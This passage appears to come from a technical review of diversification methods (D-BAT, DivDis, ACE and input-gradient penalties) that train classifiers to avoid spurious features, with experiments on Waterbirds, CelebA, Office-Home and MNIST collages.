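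Benoit and colleagues used an *agreement score* to find out what kinds of labelings the methods learn. They labeled a training set with a classifier's predictions and trained two new networks on it from different random starting points. The score is the share of unseen images on which the two networks agree. It is high for a rule that suits the networks, because both learn it in the same way, and low for arbitrary labels.

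They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs, with the ten categories divided into two classes of five. The label in the training data also always matched a different rule, which was unrelated to the object categories but easy for the network to learn. The unlabeled data had a mix rate of 0.5.

| CIFAR-10 | Agreement score | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.83 | 100 |
| Random labels on the new images | 0.63 | 50 |
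| D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1 |
| DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3 |

The classifiers from D-BAT and DivDis scored almost as high as the true labels, so they had learned rules that suited the network rather than dividing the new images arbitrarily. But most of these rules were not the intended ones. A network may therefore not find the intended feature even when it can no longer use the spurious one. A photograph has many properties, and several may be easier to learn than the one the label records.

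Pretraining changed which rule the networks learned. On Waterbirds, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 28.9% with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and 81.3% with one pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For D-BAT, the figures were 25.3% and 59.1%. The agreement scores were between 0.86 and 0.91 in all four cases, so a high score doesn't show that a classifier uses the bird.

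### Ten networks on two datasets

The largest experiment compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The networks were ResNet-50s and *vision transformers* (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Two networks started from random weights. The other eight had been pretrained on ImageNet, three with its labels and five with *self-supervised* methods, which learn from the images alone. One of the three networks pretrained with labels had also been trained to resist small deliberate changes to the image.

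The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy for Office-Home. The D-BAT columns show results for its second classifier, and the DivDis columns show results for its better head.

| Network | Waterbirds-CC: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ViT, from scratch | 13.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
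| ResNet-50, SwAV | 7.0 | 22.6 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 22.5 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-50, labels and robust training | 20.9 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 55.5 | 51.4 |
| ResNet-50, labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
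| ViT, labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |

On Waterbirds-CC, the gap between the best and second-best network was about 10 points for D-BAT and 21 for DivDis. On Office-Home, it was 17 points for D-BAT and 15 for DivDis. The ResNet-50 pretrained with labels was best on Waterbirds-CC, and the ViT pretrained with labels was best on Office-Home. ImageNet accuracy predicted these results poorly. The ViT pretrained with MAE had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning but was far behind the best network on both datasets.

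The two datasets support different conclusions about diversification. On Office-Home, most of the variation between networks was already present with ERM, so it mainly shows that some networks are better at recognizing objects. D-BAT's second classifier usually improved on ERM by a few points at most, and DivDis did worse than ERM with seven of the ten networks. DivDis may have struggled because Office-Home has 65 classes. Two heads can then give 4,225 different pairs of predictions, and DivDis has to estimate how common each pair is from small batches.

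On Waterbirds-CC, whether diversification worked depended on the network, and ERM scores alone would not have predicted the outcome. The two networks pretrained with labels had similar ERM scores, 30.1% and 33.1%, but DivDis raised the ResNet-50's score by 40 points and lowered the ViT's by 10.

Pretraining with labels may have worked well because ImageNet's categories include dozens of bird species, so a network trained to tell them apart already has detailed features of birds. If so, much of the information that singles out the bird comes from ImageNet's labels. The experiment covers only ImageNet pretraining and networks from 2021 or earlier, so it gives little indication of how the methods would work with models pretrained on much larger datasets.

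With DINO pretraining, DivDis reached only 10.3% on Office-Home, compared with 55.5% for ERM. This looks like a different kind of failure, because two heads that merely relied on different features should still recognize most of the objects. More likely, DivDis failed to train this network properly with the settings tried.

Waterbirds-CC also tests whether each method works better at particular mix rates. Its unlabeled images have a mix rate of about 0.5, which should favor DivDis. Yet D-BAT scored higher with six of the ten networks, and with the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels, the difference between the two methods was within the variation between runs. D-BAT's penalty was weak in this experiment. Its weight was at most 0.1, far below the limit of 2 at which the idealized calculation predicts problems. The mix rate seems to matter less in this setting than the sweep on MNIST-CIFAR suggests.

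### A lower score for DivDis on the same birds

Lee and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, about 12 points higher than the 70.5% that Benoit and colleagues measured with the same kind of network and pretraining. The choice of head can't explain the gap, because Lee and colleagues chose the head using 16 labels, while Benoit and colleagues used an oracle, which could only have raised their result.

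Lee and colleagues rebuilt the Waterbirds images themselves, whereas Benoit and colleagues used the version in WILDS, a benchmark collection. The DivDis code also randomly alters training images by default, a common way to improve generalization. Benoit and colleagues switched this off so that D-BAT and DivDis would train on the same images. Neither study tested these two differences separately, so it's unclear how much each affected the results.

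The figures for ERM differ even more, and in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues measured 7.0% and Benoit and colleagues 30.1%, so DivDis improved on ERM by 75 points in the first study and 40 in the second. The higher ERM figure is close to the 34.8% that Lee and colleagues found for a pair of ordinary classifiers, which suggests that their 7.0% was unusually low. The improvement is large in both studies, but its size depends on details unrelated to diversification.

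### More than two classifiers

If two classifiers miss the intended feature, a natural remedy is to train more. Benoit and colleagues tried this with the second-best network for each method and dataset, using up to five classifiers. The table gives the accuracy of the best one:

| Accuracy of the best classifier (%) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
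| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 |

Adding classifiers never raised accuracy to that of the best network. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's third, fourth and fifth classifiers each scored about 45%, well below its second. With DivDis, the best head got worse as the number of heads rose toward 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that averaging the penalty over all pairs makes it hard to optimize with more than about eight heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so each pair has very little influence on the average.

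For Waterbirds-CC there is also a simpler reason. Half of the unlabeled images show combinations of bird and background that appear in the source data, so all heads that fit that data agree on them. Two such heads can be independent only if they disagree on every image in the other half. But with two labels, three heads can't all disagree with one another on the same image, so a third head always adds to the penalty.

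D-BAT has a similar problem. If its first two classifiers confidently give opposite answers for an exception, a third can't disagree with both. The third classifier's average penalty is lowest when it gives each label a probability of one half, which it can do without learning a new feature.

This may explain why Lee and colleagues got better results with four heads than with two on images made of four small pictures. The pictures vary independently in the unlabeled data, so only one image in eight has a combination found in the labeled data. Four heads that each use a different picture therefore make independent predictions. The number of useful heads thus depends on how many features the unlabeled data separate, and standard bird images separate only two obvious ones.

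Larger D-BAT ensembles can still be useful if we average their members' predictions instead of choosing one member. Pagliardini and colleagues did this with up to five classifiers on ordinary Waterbirds and Office-Home, and found that D-BAT ensembles were more accurate than ordinary ensembles of the same size. This result doesn't contradict the table, because averaging can reduce errors even if no member has learned the intended feature.

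### When the best network depends on the unlabeled data

The mix rate is defined relative to a spurious attribute, and two networks may learn different spurious attributes from the same training data. The same unlabeled images can therefore have a different mix rate for each network. In an experiment designed to show how much this can matter for D-BAT, Benoit and colleagues compared a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a network with no special structure for images, with a ResNet18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50.

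The experiment again used CIFAR-10 photographs in two classes of five categories:

1. They began with two alternative ways of labeling the photographs, which Atanov, Filatov and colleagues had found in *Task Discovery* (2022). One is especially easy for an MLP to learn, and the other for a ResNet18.
2. They kept as training data about 12,000 photographs on which both alternatives match the true label. Each network could then fit the training data with its own shortcut.
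3. To make the shortcuts still easier, they trained each network on these photographs and used its predictions for all the others as the new version of its shortcut.
4. They assembled two unlabeled collections of about 24,000 photographs. In the first, the MLP's shortcut is always wrong and the ResNet18's is wrong half the time. The second reverses these roles.

In the first collection, the mix rate is 1 for the MLP's shortcut and 0.5 for the ResNet18's. D-BAT works best at a mix rate of 1, so it should work better with the MLP on the first collection and with the ResNet18 on the second.

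| D-BAT test accuracy (%) | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's shortcut always wrong | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| ResNet18's shortcut always wrong | 55.4 | 77.0 |

The ranking reversed, although the labeled training data were the same. When the authors changed one collection into the other in small steps, one network's accuracy fell steadily while the other's rose. A ViT and a ResNet18 showed a weaker reversal. When the ViT's shortcut was always wrong, the ViT scored 76.4% and the ResNet18 scored 58.1%. When the ResNet18's shortcut was always wrong, the ViT scored 68.1% and the ResNet18 scored 79.0%.

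The test images came from the same distribution as the unlabeled ones, so they changed as well, which makes the high scores harder to interpret. In the first collection, the MLP's shortcut is wrong on every image, so a classifier that reversed it on new images would score 100% without recognizing any objects. To fit the source data too, the network would have to memorize the training photographs or find some way to tell them from the others. That is difficult but not impossible with 12,000 photographs, and a test that included familiar combinations would have exposed such a classifier.

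The experiment is also adversarial: the authors designed the shortcuts around the two networks, so it shows how strongly the choice of network and the choice of unlabeled data can interact, but not how often they do so in ordinary datasets. The authors did not run it with DivDis, though they expect a similar dependence. They advise practitioners not to assume that the best network on one dataset will be the best on another, and suggest that future methods could give each classifier in the set a different architecture or pretraining.

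## ACE: disagreement on only part of the unlabeled data

DivDis and D-BAT each suit unlabeled data with a particular mix rate, and Benoit and colleagues found that both can lose much of their accuracy at other rates. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only a lower bound on the mix rate. A user who is confident that at least 10% of the unlabeled images are exceptions can set the bound at 0.1. ACE then trains two classifiers to disagree on the 10% of images where they are already closest to disagreeing, and ignores the rest.

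The paper is a September 2025 preprint, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, so the evidence for ACE comes from its developers. Aligned AI, a startup, partly funded the work. Fortune (2023) identified Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, as the company's cofounder and chief technology officer. It also reported that Rebecca Gorman, another author, said a patent for ACE was pending, and it was still pending when the paper came out.

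### A batch of ten images

As in DivDis, the two classifiers are heads on a shared network, and both have to fit the source labels. Write 1 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird", so that (0,1) means that head 1 answers "landbird" and head 2 answers "waterbird". For an unlabeled image $x$, let $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ be the probabilities that the heads give to "waterbird". With a batch of $N$ unlabeled images and a bound $\bar r$, split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement, ACE does the following:

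1. For each image, compute the probability of each kind of disagreement. For (0,1) it is $(1-p_1)\,p_2$, and for (1,0) it is $p_1(1-p_2)$.
2. Select the $N\bar r/2$ images with the highest probability of (0,1). Call them $S_{01}$. Select as many for (1,0) in the same way, and call them $S_{10}$.
3. Treat those labels as if they were correct and train both heads toward them.

In the simplified form that Daniels and colleagues use for their proofs, the disagreement loss is

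$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{x \in S_{01}} \ln\big((1-p_1)\,p_2\big) + \sum_{x \in S_{10}} \ln\big(p_1(1-p_2)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose a batch has ten images and the bound is 0.4, so ACE selects two images for each kind of disagreement. Early in training the heads might give these probabilities:

| | Image | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Probability of (0,1) | Probability of (1,0) | Trained toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
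| 1 | Waterbird on water | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.03 | – |
| 2 | Waterbird on water | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | – |
| 3 | Waterbird on water | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.08 | – |
| 4 | Landbird on land | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |
| 5 | Landbird on land | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | – |
| 6 | Landbird on water | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.06 | (0,1) |
| 7 | Landbird on water | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.07 | (0,1) |
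| 8 | Landbird on water | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.12 | – |
| 9 | Waterbird on land | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.36 | (1,0) |
| 10 | Waterbird on land | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.24 | (1,0) |

The loss on image 6 is $-\ln 0.36$, or 1.02. The losses on the four selected images add up to 4.78, and dividing by ten gives 0.48. The other six images contribute nothing, including image 8, an exception that ACE missed.

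Both heads classify every image in this batch by its background, so they don't yet disagree about any label. Head 1 is only slightly less confident on the exceptions. The loss amplifies this difference by pushing head 1 toward the type of bird and head 2 further toward the background.

Training a model on its own predictions in this way is called *self-training*, and the predicted labels are *pseudo-labels*. Self-training can also amplify early errors. If head 1 were slightly less confident on dark photographs than on exceptions, ACE would select the dark ones and train the heads to disagree about brightness. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a related problem in STAR and ATDOC, two older pseudo-labeling methods: spurious correlations produce wrong pseudo-labels, and training then spreads the errors. ACE is less exposed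 to this error because its pseudo-labels never give both heads the label that the background predicts.

Anumasa and colleagues also confine disagreement to part of the data, but they pick that part themselves by blurring it. ACE has to find the images for disagreement during training, which is harder.

### Raising the bound gradually

At the start of training, the ranking in step 2 is close to random, so ACE begins with a bound of zero and raises it by the same amount each epoch until it reaches the value the user chose. The heads first disagree on the few clearest candidates, and what they learn from those should improve the next ranking.

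Daniels and colleagues compared training with and without this schedule. The schedule helped substantially when the bound was 0.5 and the mix rate was low, and only modestly when the bound was 0.1. In the first case, the final bound requires more disagreements than there are exceptions, but with the schedule, the bound holds in at least the early epochs.

### When one kind of exception is rare

Splitting the bound evenly works for the joined pictures, where experimenters can make both kinds of exception equally common. The more realistic datasets are lopsided. At a mix rate of 0.5, 1,000 unlabeled images would contain about these numbers of exceptions:

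| | More common exception | Rarer exception |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 400 landbirds on water | 100 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA-CC (hair color and gender) | 490 dark-haired women | 10 blond men |
| MultiNLI-CC, two classes | 470 contradictions without a negation word | 30 other pairs with one |

Splitting a bound of 0.5 evenly would require 250 disagreements of each kind. On CelebA-CC, only 10 of the images would be blond men, so ACE would train the heads toward wrong labels on at least 240 images. For such data, Daniels and colleagues use a variant that applies one bound to the total of both kinds of disagreement.

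On balanced data, a pooled bound cannot distinguish the bird and background rules from the "either" and "both" rules. The "either" and "both" rules disagree on every exception, always with "either" giving "waterbird" and "both" giving "landbird". Separate bounds give this pair a high loss because it never disagrees in the other direction, but a pooled bound gives it zero loss, the same as the bird and background rules. This matters little on CelebA-CC, which has so few blond men that the two pairs of rules make almost the same predictions.

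In line with this reasoning, separate bounds did better on the three balanced datasets and the pooled bound on the three unbalanced ones. The choice had a large effect, and the main results for ACE use the better variant for each kind of dataset. To choose between them for a new collection of images, someone would have to know roughly how the exceptions divide, which is more than a lower bound on the mix rate.

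ACE can also use such knowledge. A user who knows that only one kind of exception can occur can drop one of the two sums in the loss, as Daniels and colleagues do when they apply ACE to tampered measurements.

### Boundaries where data are sparse

Daniels and colleagues claim three advantages for their loss over those of DivDis and D-BAT. One is that it places the boundary between classes where there are few examples. Self-training usually relies on the assumption that data form separate clusters, each containing one class. A head trained to make confident predictions on selected images has a lower loss when its boundary isn't close to them.

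D-BAT's penalty encourages confident predictions less strongly, because when one classifier is undecided, the penalty is the same whatever the other predicts. ACE's loss on a selected image is 1.39 when both heads are undecided, and it falls as soon as either head moves toward its assigned label. This applies only to selected images, so the disagreement loss doesn't prevent a decision boundary from passing through the others.

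The toy dataset suits the assumption very well. Lee and colleagues spread their points evenly over a square. Daniels and colleagues put a tight cluster in the middle of each quadrant, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to imitate two-valued features with sparse regions between them. Bird type may be such a feature, but hair color, the intended feature in their CelebA task, probably isn't, since plenty of people have hair between blond and dark.

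### Training both heads together

The second claimed advantage of ACE is stable joint training. Pagliardini and colleagues found D-BAT unstable when they trained both classifiers at once, so they trained them in sequence. D-BAT's penalty could cause this instability. If both classifiers are undecided about an image, the penalty is equally low whichever one moves to "waterbird", provided that the other moves to "landbird", and its gradient is zero when both probabilities are exactly 0.5. ACE first assigns each head a label, so the loss within a training step is just two ordinary classification losses.

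The assignments can still change between steps, because a small change in the probabilities can move an image in or out of the selected set. On the toy dataset, Daniels and colleagues trained ACE with a different optimizer from the other methods, which may mean that ACE took some care to train.

The runs on ordinary Waterbirds give some idea of each method's stability. Worst-group accuracy varied by about 2 points for ACE with a bound of 0.5 and 13 points with a bound of 0.1, compared with 8 points for DivDis and 23 points for D-BAT. ACE isn't the first to train its heads together, since DivDis does too. Joint training gives ACE a practical advantage over D-BAT, which needs a separate network for each classifier.

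### A loss that the correct classifiers minimize

The third claim is the most important one, and Daniels and colleagues prove it. They call a loss a *proper scoring rule* if no set of predictions has a lower loss than the correct ones. "Correct" here means that one classifier recovers the intended feature on the unlabeled data and the other recovers the spurious attribute. Their three propositions, for two classifiers, state when each method's disagreement loss has this property:

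| Method | The correct pair minimizes the loss |
|---|---|
| D-BAT | only at a mix rate of 1 |
| DivDis | only at the mix rate that makes the two features independent |
| ACE | whenever each kind of exception is at least as common as its bound |

The results for D-BAT and DivDis hold because neither penalty can go below zero and the correct pair reaches zero only at those mix rates.

Suppose ACE is run on 1,000 unlabeled images, including 150 landbirds on water and 150 waterbirds on land. With a bound of 0.2, it selects 100 images for each kind of disagreement. Head 1 predicts from the bird and head 2 from the background, both with complete certainty.

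1. The loss can't be negative, because it is a sum of negative logarithms of probabilities.
2. The heads give (0,1) a probability of 1 on the 150 landbirds on water and 0 on everything else. These 150 images therefore come first in the ranking.
3. ACE selects 100 of them. On each, the loss is $-\ln 1 = 0$.
4. The same holds for (1,0) and the waterbirds on land, so the total loss is zero, the lowest possible value.
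5. Now raise the bound to 0.4, so that ACE selects 200 images for each kind. Only 150 qualify, and the other 50 have a probability of 0. The correct heads' loss becomes infinite, while heads that confidently mislabel those 50 images can have a loss of zero.

The proof is correct, but the property it establishes is weak, as Daniels and colleagues note. Ordinary training, which has no disagreement loss, is also a proper scoring rule in this sense. Their rule is not *strictly* proper, because incorrect predictions can also reach the minimum. In the example with a bound of 0.2, head 1 could recognize the bird on 200 of the 300 exceptions and follow the background on the other 100, and the loss would still be zero. With a mix rate of 0.5 and a bound of 0.1, head 1 could get four fifths of the exceptions wrong with zero loss. A low bound is therefore safe but constrains the heads only weakly.

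The property also does not rule out arbitrary labelings. The four-image example that DivDis does not penalize, in which each head is right only half the time, has zero loss under ACE too at a bound of 0.5. Both methods depend on the network's inductive biases to avoid such solutions.

The proof also treats the unlabeled data as one large batch, but the experiments used batches of 64 unlabeled images. If the mix rate and the bound are both 0.1, split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement, ACE selects three images for each kind. A batch contains 3.2 landbirds on water on average, but about 37% of batches contain fewer than three. In those batches ACE trains the heads toward a wrong label on at least one image, even though the bound holds for the dataset as a whole. Setting the bound well below the mix rate makes this error rarer.

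The table also makes DivDis look slightly worse than it is, because the propositions leave out the source labels. Among heads that fit those labels, DivDis's penalty still favors the correct pair at mix rates below 0.5 on balanced data.

### Five mix rates, six datasets

To test the theory, Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with DivDis, D-BAT and ERM at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with three random seeds. They ran ACE with a bound of 0.1 and with a bound of 0.5. Besides the clusters in a square, the datasets were:

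- MNIST digits joined to clothes or to vehicles. The clothes were tops and bottoms.
- Waterbirds-CC.
- CelebA-CC with hair color as the label and gender as the spurious attribute.
- MultiNLI-CC reduced to two classes, contradiction and everything else.

The main measure is the gain over ERM, counting both heads, one for the intended feature and one for the spurious attribute. By this measure, ACE did better than DivDis and D-BAT when its bound on the mix rate held and was fairly close to the true rate. DivDis and D-BAT did worse as the mix rate moved away from the values in their propositions.

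That statement also indicates when ACE loses its advantage. A bound of 0.5 is false at mix rates of 0.1 and 0.25, while a bound of 0.1 is true at all five mix rates but very loose at the higher ones. The abstract's claim that ACE matches or outperforms existing methods therefore depends on a well-chosen bound.

The paper shows the results for each dataset only as graphs. On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis was more accurate on the intended feature than on the spurious attribute. Daniels and colleagues find this notable because the training data support both equally and ERM tends to learn the spurious one. A measure that counts both heads therefore understates the value of DivDis to somebody who only wants the bird classifier.

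ACE's two bounds rank differently by worst-group accuracy than the theory suggests. On Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, the authors read their graphs as showing that ACE with a bound of 0.5 did about as well as or better than every other method at nearly all mix rates, including rates at which the bound is false. Perhaps the gradual schedule limits the harm from a false bound, or perhaps, on photographs and text, strong pressure to disagree helps more than some wrong pseudo-labels hurt. Either way, whether the bound holds seems to matter less on realistic data than the proof suggests.

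Unequal groups also change which mix rate suits DivDis. If a share $a$ of the unlabeled images has the intended feature and a share $b$ has the spurious attribute, the two are independent at a mix rate of

$$r^* = a(1-b) + (1-a)\,b.$$

$r^*$ is 0.5 if either share is one half. In the CelebA-CC data with a mix rate of 0.75, about 8% of the people are blond and 80% are women, so $r^*$ is also 0.75. DivDis's penalty therefore suits these data well, but it would be badly matched to balanced data with the same mix rate, where $r^*$ would be 0.5.

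### How fair was the test to the older methods?

Daniels and colleagues chose the settings of all methods without target labels, using the total validation loss, which is the sum of the source loss and the disagreement loss on held-out data. They tuned the weight of the disagreement loss once per dataset, at mix rates mostly close to 0.5, and kept it for the whole sweep. The weights ranged from 1 to 8 for ACE, from 1 to 64 for DivDis and from 0.01 to 0.3 for D-BAT.

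Choosing settings by total validation loss is closer to real use than tuning on labeled target images, which the DivDis and D-BAT papers both did to some extent. It also favors ACE, because the loss tracked test accuracy almost perfectly for ACE but tracked it well for DivDis and D-BAT only when the mix rate suited the method. The ACE paper acknowledges that the criterion is less principled for D-BAT, and it uses source loss instead to decide when to stop training D-BAT. D-BAT also trains two separate networks, so each was given half the batch size and half the epochs to keep the total computation similar.

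The same experiments test Lee and colleagues' claim that source data are enough to choose DivDis's settings. Under complete correlation, DivDis's source loss had almost no relation to its test error. For ACE, runs with a lower source loss tended to have a higher test error. That makes sense if both heads follow the spurious attribute in the runs that fit the source data best.

All of these experiments use two labels and two heads. Three heads can already disagree in six ways, each with its own bound unless the user pools them. The paper doesn't test how well that works.

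### Ordinary Waterbirds

ACE is designed for complete correlation, but users can rarely be sure that their data contain no exceptions. Daniels and colleagues therefore also trained the methods on the ordinary Waterbirds set, in which 5% of the images are minority examples. They kept the earlier settings but left out the gradual schedule. For the last column of the table, they trained the second classifier on background labels for the source images instead of bird labels.

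| Accuracy (%) | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group | Bird, worst group, with background labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 75.6 ± 7.0 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 66.9 ± 3.2 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 54.3 ± 8.8 |
| ERM | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 | – |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 50.3 ± 5.4 |

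ACE with a bound of 0.5 beat DivDis by 3 points in the worst group, which is well within the variation between runs, but it was 18 points better at recognizing the background. This helps if someone has to compare the two classifiers and work out what each has learned, but it doesn't improve the bird classifier.

With a bound of 0.1, ACE scored only 3 points more than ERM. The bound holds easily here, since about half of the unlabeled images are exceptions, so the correct pair minimizes the disagreement loss. This is good evidence that a valid bound loses most of the benefit if it is loose.

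D-BAT did much worse than ERM, and its results varied enormously between runs. Background labels raised its average accuracy on birds from 60.2% to 89.6%. Daniels and colleagues think the labels help its first classifier learn a cleaner background rule, which gives the second a clearer rule to disagree with. The labels add information only because the background doesn't match the bird in some training images. If it always matched, they would be identical to the bird labels.

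The older methods scored far higher in their own papers, with a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% for DivDis and an average accuracy of 88.7% for D-BAT. Both papers used target labels for tuning, so the lack of them probably explains part of the difference. ACE's 70.9% is between JTT's 62.5% when tuned on average accuracy and its 86.7% when tuned on worst-group accuracy. JTT still seems the better choice for a dataset with known exceptions and some group labels for validation.

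For these results, Daniels and colleagues used labeled test data to decide which head to score as the bird classifier and which as the background classifier. With two heads this is a single decision, and an easy one if the heads have learned clearly different rules. The figures therefore measure whether ACE can learn a bird classifier, not whether a user without labels could identify that head.

### Estimating the bound from validation loss

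A user may not know how many exceptions the unlabeled data contain. Daniels and colleagues suggest training ACE repeatedly with progressively higher bounds and watching the validation loss. For validation, they average the disagreement loss over only the selected images, so that it doesn't grow just because ACE selects more of them.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 held-out unlabeled images are exceptions. With a bound of 0.1 or 0.2, the heads can disagree on exceptions, and the average loss should be low. At 0.4, at least 100 of the 400 selected images show familiar combinations. The heads have learned from the source labels to agree on those, so the loss should rise. The user would choose the highest bound before the loss rises.

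In practice the loss doesn't stay flat and then jump. Daniels and colleagues tried many combinations of a total bound and a bound for the rarer kind of exception on four image datasets, and smoothed the results to estimate how the loss depends on both bounds. The signal was very strong on the joined pictures and moderately strong on Waterbirds and CelebA. They chose the highest bound whose loss was within the lowest 20%.

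The ACE paper calls this threshold ad hoc because its authors picked it while looking at the true mix rates and the test accuracies, which a user wouldn't have. They haven't checked whether 20% works for other datasets or networks. One passage describes the 20% as a percentile and another as a share of the range between the lowest and highest loss, and these could give different bounds. The procedure takes many training runs, though it doesn't use target labels.

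It can fail altogether if the network can tell source images from unlabeled ones, which is also D-BAT's main limitation. Heads that disagree on an image merely because it is unlabeled could satisfy any bound, including one far above the mix rate. The validation loss would stay low at every bound, so the user would conclude that nearly every unlabeled image is an exception. Daniels and colleagues list such irrelevant disagreement and sensitivity to the bound as ACE's two basic limitations. They suggest adding a penalty from domain adaptation that makes the network's features for source and unlabeled images more alike, but leave this to future work.

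## Diverse classifiers without suitable unlabeled data

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all need unlabeled images in which bird and background sometimes don't match, and such images may not exist. Researchers have tried three alternatives: comparing how classifiers respond to small changes in the training images, generating artificial images, and making classifiers disagree on the hardest training images.

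### Penalizing similar gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train many classifiers at once on the labeled data alone. They compare the classifiers' *input gradients*, which measure how fast a classifier's score changes when each part of its input changes slightly. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the scores that two classifiers give to their predicted classes, and let $h$ be the features of a training image. The penalty for that image is the dot product

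$$\delta_{12}(h) = \nabla_h g_1(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_2(h).$$

The full loss is the sum of the classifiers' classification losses plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the penalties over all pairs of classifiers and all training images.

The reasoning uses a linear approximation. Close to a training image $h_0$, a classifier's score is about

$$g(h) \approx g(h_0) + (h - h_0) \cdot \nabla_h g(h_0).$$

The source labels fix the first term, so classifiers with different gradients have to give different scores as $h$ moves away from $h_0$.

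To see the penalty at work, let $b$ be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $c$ be 1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose a classifier's score for "waterbird" is $ab + (1-a)c$. Under complete correlation $b = c$, so every value of $a$ fits the training data equally well. The gradient is $(a, 1-a)$, which gives these penalties:

| First classifier | Second classifier | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
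| Background ($a=0$) | Background ($a=0$) | 1 |
| Equal mix ($a=0.5$) | Equal mix ($a=0.5$) | 0.5 |
| Bird ($a=1$) | Background ($a=0$) | 0 |
| $2b - c$ ($a=2$) | $2c - b$ ($a=-1$) | −4 |

The last pair has the lowest penalty of the four, but its two rules make the same decisions as the bird and background rules. For a waterbird on land, $2b - c$ is 3 and $2c - b$ is −3. In this simple case, the penalty separates the bird rule from the background rule without any unlabeled data.

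### Different pixels of the same digit

In real images, the bird and the background each span many inputs rather than one. A handwritten 0 likewise differs from a 1 in many pixels, especially near the middle. If one classifier uses one of these pixels and a second uses the pixel next to it, their gradients have a dot product of zero, but they give the same answer for nearly every digit. Pagliardini and colleagues make the general objection that there are many ways for two networks to have orthogonal gradients while encoding identical information.

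Teney and colleagues had this problem when they first trained their classifiers one after another. Each new classifier used another pixel of the digit, and none used a different part of the image, even after a very large number had been trained. Training them all together worked much better, presumably because there are too few easy pixels for many classifiers that must all differ from one another. D-BAT can train its classifiers in sequence because it compares their predictions on new combinations. A second classifier that used another pixel of the same digit would still agree with the first on those combinations, so the penalty would stay high.

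Two classifiers can also lower the gradient penalty by becoming more confident, without becoming more different. If the score is a probability $p$, its gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so two identical classifiers can reduce their penalty more than 600-fold by becoming 99% certain instead of 50% certain. This may not matter much in practice, since Teney and colleagues report that gradients taken before the conversion to probabilities seem to work equally well.

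### Collages in which every part predicts the label

The main test uses four-picture collages of the kind Lee and colleagues later used to test DivDis. Each collage combines an MNIST digit, an SVHN house number, a Fashion-MNIST pullover or coat, and a CIFAR-10 car or truck. In the 51,200 training collages, all four pictures match the label. In each of the four test sets, only one picture matches the label and the other three are random, so a classifier can beat 50% accuracy only if it uses the matching picture.

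The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier for each picture. For the last row, the researchers trained classifiers on collages in which only that picture matched the label.

| Accuracy of the best classifier (%) | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary classifiers | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 with the gradient penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
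| 32 with the gradient penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 with the gradient penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

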